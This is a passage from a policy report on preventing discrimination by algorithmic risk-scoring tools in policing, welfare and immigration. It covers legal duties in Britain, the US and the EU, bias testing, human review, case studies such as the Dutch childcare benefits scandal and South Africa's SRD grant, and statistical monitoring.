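Two other documents have narrower subjects. General Recommendation 36, which the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination adopted in 2020, covers police profiling. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, concern data about Indigenous peoples.

| Precaution | Who advises it | Failure it guards against | Legal duty? |
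|---|---|---|---|
| Involve affected people early | UK government, FRA | Developers overlook harms that those affected would have spotted | Mostly advice |
| Assess effects on rights before use | UN committee, UK government, FRA | Accuracy tests miss other kinds of harm | Yes for equality in Britain; from December 2027 for many EU public bodies |
| Test combined groups | Mittelstadt | Averages hide harm to, say, migrant women | No explicit duty |
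| Use ethnicity data in bias tests | ICO, UN committee | Nobody can measure a disparity | A permission with strict limits |
| Give communities a say over their data | CARE principles | Outsiders use a community's data against it | Advice |
| Keep data given for help away from punishment | UK government, through its rules on purpose | People stop asking for help | Partly, with wide exceptions |
| Give more weight to wrongful suspicion | UK government, in part | Honest people bear the cost of the tool | Left to the agency |

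### Duties in Britain and the United States

Britain's main equality duty for public bodies, the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Under the *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, a team must therefore assess a project's effect on equality before deciding to start or buy it, while implementing it and afterwards. The team can choose the format, and publishing the assessment is good practice but not required. If the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the agency must also complete a data protection impact assessment before using the data.

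In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Nobody had proved that it was biased. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret, but the judges held that commercial secrecy did not release the force from its duty. A developer who can't show a British force how a tool performs for different groups therefore creates a legal problem for the client.

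The equality duty governs how an authority reaches a decision, so an authority that has properly considered a disparity may still go ahead. It then has to justify the disparity under the separate ban on indirect discrimination. The UK government also tells teams to avoid positive discrimination, which makes it risky to set different thresholds for different ethnic groups.

Federal protection against indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call "disparate impact", has shrunk in the United States. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including many police forces. For decades, Justice Department rules under Title VI also covered practices with discriminatory effects. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed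 those rules.

The ban on intentional discrimination remains, but intent is hard to prove when a model never receives anyone's race. Some state laws still cover unintentional discrimination. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, lets people sue state and local authorities over methods that have a racially discriminatory effect. A developer working for an Illinois police force therefore still has to look for disparities that the Justice Department has stopped pursuing.

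### The AI Act's duties for high-risk tools

The EU's duties are more detailed, but most have yet to take effect. They cover high-risk systems, which include many tools for policing, migration control and decisions about public benefits. The AI Act calls a developer a "provider", and the amended text defines the term to include a public authority that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An agency that builds its own tool will therefore have both the developer's and the deployer's duties.

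Article 9 requires the developer to run a risk management system for as long as the tool exists. The developer must identify foreseeable risks to people's rights, including the rights of vulnerable groups, reduce them through the design, and add controls for whatever risk remains. Article 10 requires the developer to look for biases in the data that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. For enforcement records, looking for these biases matters more than checking each entry for errors.

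Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess a high-risk tool's effects on rights before they use it. The assessment has to describe:

- how, how often and for how long the deployer will use the tool
- which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

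The deployer reports the results to a national supervisor, and a summary goes into a public database. Police, migration, asylum and border authorities do not have to publish theirs, so outsiders will see the least in the areas where suspicion often has the most serious consequences.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028. Uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as policing and benefits, have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the need for changes partly to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

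A developer can also avoid the duties by concluding that a tool in a listed area doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it performs only a "preparatory task". This exemption doesn't cover tools that profile individuals, but a developer might still claim it for FRA's example of software that assesses an asylum seeker's language to help establish where the person comes from. An uncorrected error in that assessment could lead to the person being refused asylum. Some of FRA's interviewees also wondered whether simple statistical models count as AI. FRA wants a broad definition, because simple models can discriminate too.

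Mittelstadt expects the rights assessments to be less thorough than they sound. Deployers will fill in a questionnaire, which may become box-ticking, and can sometimes rely on someone else's assessment. They will also complete it before using the tool, so it can't show how the tool affects people in practice. Equality bodies named by their governments can look further by demanding a high-risk tool's documentation and, if that is not enough, asking the national supervisor to arrange tests.

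### How developers assess these risks now

FRA's researchers interviewed 38 people about tools in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Twenty-six worked for organisations that developed or used AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement or public benefits, and 12 were experts on such systems. None of the developers or deployers assessed effects on fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance and business or legal risks.

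Interviewees were more aware of discrimination than those FRA had interviewed for a similar study in 2020, but they didn't always act on that awareness. One organisation that used AI in employment had measured bias by gender and age but took no new steps afterwards. In public benefits, five of the eight interviewees from developers and deployers raised the risk of bias unprompted, but none mentioned the right to social security.

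Only three interviewees built or used law-enforcement tools, and two of them knew of no particular risk to rights. The third used a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, violence and self-harm. This person said two audits had found no bias related to the system's variables, but an expert told FRA that the system appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. Both could be right if the auditors examined only those variables and ethnicity was not among them.

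Another tool estimates whether a theft or burglary report is false. An expert who had helped develop it thought the risks to rights were very limited, because police judgments are biased even without it. Other experts pointed out that it analyses reports written by police officers, who may introduce bias, and that it could disproportionately affect immigrants and others who speak the language less well. If it did, police would disbelieve more victims from these groups, and the records would under-count crimes against them even more. One expert said the deployer had carried out no assessment because it believed the tool did not process personal data.

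The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and the interviews took place before the high-risk duties applied. But the gap between the prison audits and the expert's account is a good reason to start an assessment with the people affected rather than the model's variables.

FRA recommends four steps, which a team with legal, technical and social expertise should document:

1. Describe the tool, its data and how the agency will use it.
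2. Identify who could be affected, including groups in vulnerable situations.
3. Assess and reduce the effects on rights, always including privacy, equality and access to a remedy.
4. Decide whether the remaining interference is necessary and proportionate, compared with alternatives that don't use AI.

A prison service that followed these steps would list Roma prisoners in the second step and compare their scores with other prisoners' in the third, even if ethnicity was not an input. The UN committee recommends regulating police profiling systems before buying or deploying them. For facial recognition, it suggests a pilot supervised by an independent body whose members reflect the population's diversity.

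There is little evidence that such assessments prevent harm. FRA found few examples of safeguards with proven effects, and usually could not tell why interviewees had chosen a safeguard or whether anyone had tested it. Amsterdam's welfare model passed three reviews before its pilot failed, which suggests that a paper assessment can identify questions for a trial but can't replace it.

### Involving people who can still change the project

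The UK government advises teams to involve the people most affected in designing and testing the tool, for instance through focus groups or design workshops. Teams should ask who could be harmed, how risks and benefits are distributed, and which experiences the team lacks. Civil society groups can help them reach people who would not answer an official invitation. FRA gives similar advice, but an Article 27 assessment is not required to include consultation.

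Some evidence suggests that affected people notice risks that developers miss. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public, including six in a country where police use the tool for spotting false reports. Two of the six warned that bias could lead to discrimination. Their main worry was secrecy, and one asked how anyone could complain about a system they had never heard of. Although they had no inside knowledge, they raised problems that two of the three law-enforcement practitioners had not seen.

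People can notice a risk and still not act on it. Amsterdam, for example, continued with its welfare model after the Participation Council had asked it to stop.

Critics object that an agency can hold a consultation after it has made the main decisions, ignore the objections and then cite the meetings as proof of public support. Official guidance gives some grounds for this suspicion, since the *Data and AI Ethics Framework* lists better adoption of new tools among the benefits of engagement. A team that consults people to get its tool adopted has little incentive to listen when they say it should not exist. Organisers also tend to recruit people already willing to work with them, as happened at the British police workshop.

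One argument for consulting marginalised groups is that refusing to do so leaves every decision to insiders, and FRA's interviews show how much insiders can overlook. This argument is convincing only if the consultation can change the outcome. The agency should hold it before signing a contract and tell participants which decisions are still open, including whether to build the tool. It should publish the objections with its answers and let participants state publicly that they disagree. If the agency can't name any objection that would make it stop, it is only informing participants.

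### Testing combined groups

Like the adviser who warned Amsterdam about migrant women, Mittelstadt points out that testing one characteristic at a time can hide unlawful disparities that affect only a combined group. In this hypothetical example, each of the four combined groups contains 1,000 honest benefit claimants, and the table shows the share whom a tool wrongly flags:

| | Women | Men | Both |
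|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Non-migrants | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Migrant women are three times as likely as migrant men to be wrongly flagged, but a developer who tested sex and migration status separately would find no difference.

Broad categories can hide a disparity. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* points out that sorting people into "White", "Black", "Asian" or "Other" can mask the situation of Gypsy, Roma and Traveller communities.

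Combined groups are difficult to test because they soon become very small. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 96 combinations. Amsterdam's roughly 3,400 training cases would give an average of 35 people in each. If the tool wrongly flagged 10% of a group of that size, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. Even if the tool treated every group equally, about five of the 96 tests would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

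A developer can choose in advance a few combinations of characteristics to test, with advice from people who know where harm is likely, and then check whether any gap also appears in new cases. The UK government also suggests collecting more data about under-represented groups. The drawback for an enforcement tool is that getting new outcome data about a group usually means checking more of its members. Pooling several years of random checks avoids singling the group out, but conditions may change over that time.

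Testing combined groups can reveal a problem, as the Barcelona hiring audit did when it separated women by age and type of job, but there is much less evidence on how to correct one. An expert told FRA that removing one bias can increase others, especially for overlapping groups such as women from a migrant background.

### Ethnicity data under strict limits

As the US tax study showed, nobody can measure a racial gap without knowing or estimating people's race. But ethnicity data are dangerous in the hands of an agency that punishes people, as the registers of colonial India show. The EU allows their use in bias tests under strict conditions, which the amended AI Act sets out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*:

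1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures protect the data, including replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
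6. It records why using the data was strictly necessary.

Before 2026 this permission covered only developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extended it to deployers of those systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from using a service. Article 4a specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as happens with feedback loops in enforcement tools.

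The extension does not require anyone to test for bias. Developers of high-risk tools will have to do so under Article 10, but they can already use the permission to prepare. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked that such use remain limited to what is strictly necessary, as National Law Review reports, and the final text keeps that requirement.

The rule covers ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, but not nationality, sex or age. A city can therefore compare foreign women with Dutch women under ordinary data protection law, but needs Article 4a to compare Roma women with others. Nationality is a poor substitute for ethnicity because it misses minority citizens. A recruitment-tool developer who used nationality as a substitute admitted to FRA that it was just the best measure available.

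Two of the conditions could hinder good testing. The fourth appears to make it harder to share the data with an outside auditor. The fifth requires deleting the data once the bias is corrected, but bias can return or change direction, as it did in Amsterdam. The agency would then have to justify collecting the data again.

In Britain, the ICO points developers to a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 that allows them to use ethnicity and some other sensitive data to monitor equality of treatment, but not to make decisions about particular individuals. The UN committee recommends that states regularly collect data on police stops, broken down by ethnicity and overlapping characteristics, with the reason for each stop and its outcome. Such data would let a developer calculate hit rates for combined groups as well.

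### A say for communities over their data

Protecting each person's privacy doesn't protect their community from conclusions about it as a whole. If a model learns to rate people from a certain reservation as riskier, that will affect even residents whose records were never in the training data. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) address this for Indigenous peoples.

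Under the principles, the developer of an enforcement tool would need an agreement with the people's own governing body before adding records about its members to a dataset. The agreement could let that body reject certain uses, see the test results by group and withdraw permission later. It would cover aggregated statistics as well as personal files, because a table of arrests by community can strengthen official suspicion of everyone in a community even though it identifies nobody. This is stricter than the UK government's general advice to publish data openly if it is neither personal nor sensitive.

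Agencies seem to have little experience of applying these principles to enforcement tools, so nobody knows how well they would reduce discrimination. Some communities have no recognised body that can speak for everyone, and leaders may not represent the members whom police stop most often. Withdrawing a group's records from testing can also make bias harder to detect, because the agency may still use the tool on members of that group. An agreement should therefore cover use of both the tool and the data.

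### Keeping help separate from punishment

People tell doctors, social workers and benefit officers things they would not tell the police. If these details later raise a risk score, people who sought help will look more suspicious than those who did not, and others may stop seeking it. Essex Police's use of mental health problems as a marker of criminality creates this risk.

FRA's study includes a tool that searches asylum hearings for information to pass to the security authorities. One deployer described the transfer as a "one-way ticket" because the security authorities never report back, so the deployer can't find out how often the tool casts suspicion on innocent people.

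Data protection law generally lets an authority use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them, but makes wide exceptions for fighting crime and collecting tax. Asking for consent is rarely a solution. As the *Data and AI Ethics Framework* explains, people who need welfare benefits cannot get them elsewhere, so they can seldom consent freely.

The UK government advises teams to list every piece of data, explain why they need it and say what would happen without it. A developer can test the last point by training the model with and without information that people gave to get help. If the model is almost as accurate without it, there is little case for keeping it. If accuracy drops sharply, the agency still has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth discouraging people from seeking help.

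The two purposes cannot always be separated, as in child protection. The Colorado tool's scores seem to have helped social workers protect children, but they could also contribute to a family losing a child.

### How much a wrongful suspicion should count

For tools that flag fraudulent claims, the UK government suggests that equal error rates between groups may be the most relevant measure of fairness. But a tool that wrongly flags 40% of honest people in every group would meet that standard. An agency that uses such a tool also has to decide how much harm to honest people it will accept for each fraudulent claim it finds.

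Let C be the harm of checking an honest person, M the harm of missing a wrong claim, and p the chance that a claim is wrong. Checking does more good than harm if pM is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

$$p>\frac{C}{C+M}$$

If a needless check and a missed claim do equal harm, the agency should check only claims that are more likely than not to be wrong. If a needless check does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 75%.

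Every threshold implies a weighting of needless investigations against missed cases, even if nobody chose it. By setting its threshold at 0.56, Amsterdam appears to have treated a needless investigation as slightly worse than a missed case. But if a score of 0.56 really meant a chance of about 9%, as the rough calculation for ordinary applicants suggested, the city was treating a missed case as about ten times worse than a needless investigation. A higher threshold protects people less if past over-checking has inflated their group's scores, so the developer has to correct the scores first.

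Some of FRA's interviewees mentioned, as a safeguard, setting a tool to produce more false positives and telling staff about this to discourage them from trusting it blindly. This might make sense if checking a false positive takes only a few minutes of an official's time, but in an enforcement tool it would place more honest people under suspicion.

The harm of a needless check also depends on the person. A week's delay in payment may be a nuisance to someone with savings but leave someone else without food. The agency can make checks less harmful for everyone, for instance by continuing payments during an inquiry and sending a letter before considering a home visit.

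## Running the tool: review, notice, appeal, monitoring and withdrawal

Continued payments and careful letters protect people only if the agency arranges them before the tool flags anyone. By the first day of use, the deployer needs answers to five questions. These answers would suit a benefit-fraud tool:

| Question | Suitable answer |
|---|---|
| What may a flag trigger? | A check of the file, while payments continue |
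| Who reviews it? | A trained official with the full file, enough time to read it and the authority to clear the case |
| What does the agency tell the person? | That software selected the claim, which facts raised concern and what evidence would settle the matter |
| How can the person contest the result? | Online, by phone or in person, with new evidence, before a different official |
| Who can switch the tool off? | A named manager whose own targets do not depend on it |

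Someone who receives a penalty should be told which facts in their own file led to it, even though agencies often object that explaining a flag teaches people how to cheat. That objection is a reason to keep the model's exact weights confidential, and sometimes to delay notice until a check has begun. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require deployers of many high-risk tools to tell people that the tools are being used on them, though police have separate rules.

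The agency also needs a log of each case: the score, the model version, the input data, the reviewer's decision and reasons, and the result of any appeal. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats such logs as a condition for independent scrutiny, even when nobody can fully explain the model. It adds that organisations rarely share internal audit results with outsiders, so an external auditor should also have access to the log.

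### When reviewers correct a model and when they defer to it

Agencies often present human review as the main protection against a model's errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) warns that fraud examiners may rely too heavily on a risk score or look for the kinds of fraud they already know. Ugale regards these as predictable habits of people working under pressure, and wants agencies to run pilots that test how examiners use a tool. Most studies that have measured how people use such tools come from child protection and the courts.

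In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a score when deciding which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A software fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff unknowingly saw some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. They had other information about the family and could notice when the score did not match it.

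Staff in the same county also reduced a racial gap. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared four years of real decisions with what the tool would have decided alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was 20% for the tool and 9% for the staff. This shows that the staff were not simply approving the scores, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

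Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90% of the bail judges they studied made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% outperformed it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. Letting reviewers override a tool is therefore of little use unless they have relevant information that it lacks.

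Reviewers can also override a tool's results more often for one group than for another. In Kentucky, a 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Unequal overrides could also create a disparity when a fraud tool makes equal errors across groups. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 50 people in each of two groups, and reviewers clear 15 of them in group A but 30 in group B. Investigators will then look into 35 honest people in group A and 20 in group B. Developers therefore have to measure errors both before and after review.

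The evidence on deference is mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, which did not find that people trusted an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern, but it took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination. The experiments used hypothetical cases, so they can't show what officials do with a long queue of real ones.

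An agency can directly measure how much reviewers defer to the score by hiding it from them in a random sample of cases. If reviewers confirm 90% of flags when they see the score and 50% when they don't, the score is changing many of their decisions. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions hides the score for all the advance requests its staff review.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

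Parents in the Netherlands who use registered childcare can claim a benefit that the tax authority pays in advance and settles later. From 2013 the authority used a model to score applications for the risk of mistakes and fraud. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, although foreign nationals living there lawfully can also qualify. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that an official examined the applications with the highest scores but was not told why a score was high. The official could therefore check the paperwork, but not whether nationality had contributed to the family's selection.

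Staff also used nationality when looking for organised fraud. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that these practices were unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held records it did not need of a second nationality for 1.4 million Dutch citizens. It imposed a fine of €2.75 million in 2021.

If parents could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves, officials could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused the usual repayment arrangements to parents they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. People lost savings, homes, jobs and relationships. According to Statistics Netherlands, the authorities placed more than 1,100 children of affected parents outside the home between 2015 and 2020, though this count does not show that the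 debts were the cause.

Parents had little chance to correct a mistake, because the authority often didn't tell them what they had done wrong or which document was missing. Some who requested their files received blacked-out pages. Going to court seldom helped, because the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019 that a family could lose its entire benefit over a minor fault.

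In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that all three branches of the state had failed and that the same thing could happen again.

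An early estimate put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. The harm cannot all be attributed to the model, because the larger figure also includes people harmed by the strict repayment rules, and some investigations began with a suspected childminding agency rather than a score. But a clear letter and a fair appeal would have protected families no matter how officials came to suspect them.

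### Automated refusals in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults without enough money to support themselves. Its vetting system checks applicants against government databases and bank accounts rather than predicting fraud from enforcement records, so it is relevant here for how it treated people it wrongly refused.

In a January 2025 judgment of the High Court in Pretoria, Twala (2025) described how these checks failed. The databases covered areas such as tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and people stayed on them after their circumstances changed. The bank check counted all money paid into an account during the month as income, including money applicants were holding for someone else. If the total exceeded R624, the South African Social Security Agency refused the grant. When the two checks disagreed, the agency followed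 the bank check, although it had called that check a blunt instrument in its own reports.

Applicants could appeal only online, within 90 days, and could not submit new evidence. Someone refused because of a loan from a relative therefore had no way to prove it was a loan. The government conceded in court that this appeal process was too narrow.

Approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the government made applications online-only. Automation can't explain the whole drop, because the government also lowered the income limit then, from R595 to R350. It later raised the limit to R624 in a court settlement.

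The National Treasury argued that such a large programme needed safeguards against misuse, and that without the bank check the grant would go to people who did not need it. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but found that these excluded eligible people and served to cut spending. The court struck down both automated checks and defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments. It also ordered the government to accept applications at the agency's offices and new evidence on appeal. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that automated decisions can be lawful, but that agencies have to monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements.

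The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations that brought the case told the judges that the databases had wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that the agency had rejected 99% of appeals. The high rejection rate shows little about how many refusals were right, because an appeal that excludes new evidence mostly repeats the first check.

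Damons (2026) reports in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* that the judges at the hearing questioned whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones or digital skills, and that the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. On 25 November the court had still not ruled. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people receive the grant and that the government has put off its permanent replacement until the court rules.

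### What outsiders could learn about UK immigration tools

People can challenge a tool only if they know it exists. In *Automated Discrimination*, Chiusi (2026) drew on expert interviews, published research and freedom of information requests to try to map the AI used in UK immigration control. The resulting report, published in October for the campaign group Open Rights Group, lists tools in use or on trial that estimate asylum seekers' ages, summarise their interviews, search phones, prioritise cases and mark possible sham marriages with a red or green light.

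It could establish much less about how these tools work, because officials often cited national security when they refused requests or removed details from documents. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* quotes Chiusi's complaint that the public cannot even find out whether Cerberus, a border risk-assessment programme, uses fixed rules or machine learning. Without scores, outcomes and error rates for each group, nobody outside the Home Office can measure whether such tools discriminate. Chiusi's conclusion that they encode discrimination is therefore an inference from the kind of technology and the politics around it. The Open Rights Group, which also campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, has stronger evidence of secrecy than of bias.

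Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* investigates two tools, using ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information responses. One of the tools uses the language model GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews, and all asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026. In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. Between April and July 2026, Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries, and Open Rights Group reports that this sample had a higher error rate than the pilot.

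If 9% of 10,000 summaries were faulty, checking 0.3% would mean reading 30 summaries and finding about three of the 900 faulty ones. Caseworkers might notice some of the others, but asylum seekers can't help find them, because the Home Office doesn't tell them that software summarised their interviews. It could send each person the summary and invite corrections before deciding the case. That would also give the Home Office far more information about errors than its present sample does.

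### How long it takes to detect a difference

Even an agency that checks its decisions carefully will struggle to detect unequal errors in a small group. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 10% of applicants in one group and 13% in another. The agency wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of applicants it needs in each group is

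$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.0900+0.1131)}{0.03^2}\approx 1{,}770$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. A group with 200 applicants a year would take about nine years to reach that number. If the other group is so large that its rate is known almost exactly, about 840 applicants from the small group are enough, but reaching that number still takes more than four years.

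Pooling several years makes smaller gaps detectable:

| Period | Applicants in each group | Lowest rate reliably distinguishable from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 | About 20% |
| 3 years | 600 | About 15% |
| 9 years | 1,800 | About 13% |

Pooling works only if the tool, the rules and the applicants stay much the same, which is unlikely over nine years. In the meantime, the agency can read cases in depth. If a particular fault, such as a misread foreign payslip, affects one in ten of a group's flags, a random sample of 30 of the group's flagged files has a 96% chance of including at least one example. The reviewers should include someone who knows the group's circumstances and has no stake in the tool. They won't get a precise error rate, but they may find a cause that the agency can correct immediately.

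A cautious stopping rule is also useful, because it lets the agency act before the evidence is conclusive. For example, the agency could suspend the tool as soon as it has wrongly flagged 25 of the 200 people the agency expects from the small group that year. If the true rate of wrong flags is 10%, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about one year in seven. If the true rate is 13%, the chance of a suspension is about 60% in a single year and about 85% over two years. If the rate has doubled to 20%, suspension within the year is almost certain.

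Acting early causes false alarms. An agency that applied the rule to five such groups would suspend a sound tool in about half of all years. Suspension therefore has to cause little disruption, with staff returning to ordinary screening or random checks for a few weeks while the readers examine the 25 files. The agency should restart the tool only if it can explain the flags or has corrected their cause. Managers should set the number before launch, when nobody yet knows which result would be convenient.

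All these calculations depend on investigators recognising wrongful flags, and those biased against a group may fail to do so. A second official should therefore judge a random sample of cases again without knowing the first decision or the person's group, where the file allows it.

### Signs of failure and what to do about them

Some problems appear in the log long before a comparison of error rates becomes conclusive.

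| Sign | Possible causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One group's share of flags jumps | New software, changed data or different applicants | Run last year's cases through the current version |
| The hit rate falls | Changed behaviour, new rules or an outdated model | Compare it with the hit rate of random checks |
| Reviewers almost never disagree | Deference, lack of time or fear of blame | Hide some scores and add cases known to be in order |
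| Appeals succeed mostly for one group | More errors about that group, or better help with appeals | Reopen similar cases, including those without an appeal |

If last year's cases now get different scores, the software has changed, and the agency can go back to the earlier version. If the scores are the same, the cause is the new applicants or their data. For instance, a field might be blank for people who filled in a translated version of that year's benefit form.

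A tool's hit rate can fall without the tool getting worse. Suppose it falls from 30% to 21% while the rate for random checks falls from 10% to 7%. The tool is still three times as good as chance, and there are fewer wrong claims to find. If the random rate stays at 10%, the tool has become less useful, and the case for investigating the people it flags is weaker. The agency should not retrain the tool only on cases that the tool selected.

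Reviewers who approve every flag are easy to identify when the hit rate is low. If investigators find a problem in only 30% of the cases that reviewers pass on, the reviewers should have been able to clear at least some of the other 70%. Their manager should first find out how long they have for each file and what happens to someone who clears a case that later turns out to be fraud. An official who is blamed only for missed fraud has good reason to approve every flag.

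Appeal results need the most careful interpretation. If 40% of appeals from group A succeed but only 10% from group B, the tool may be wrong about A more often. Or the officials who hear appeals may dismiss B's too quickly. People in B may also lack advice or be afraid to complain, so that their strongest cases are never appealed. Reopening a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed can help show which explanation is right.

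An agency can withdraw a tool quickly only if it has kept another way to screen cases, as Amsterdam had when it went back to screening by caseworkers. It can also give the tool an expiry date, so that managers have to justify continuing to use it instead of waiting for critics to prove harm. After a withdrawal, the agency still has to tell the people the tool may have harmed, reopen their cases and repay them where necessary. It should also mark the record of every investigation that began with a flag from the tool. Otherwise those records will look like ordinary enforcement records, and the developer of the next model may train on them.
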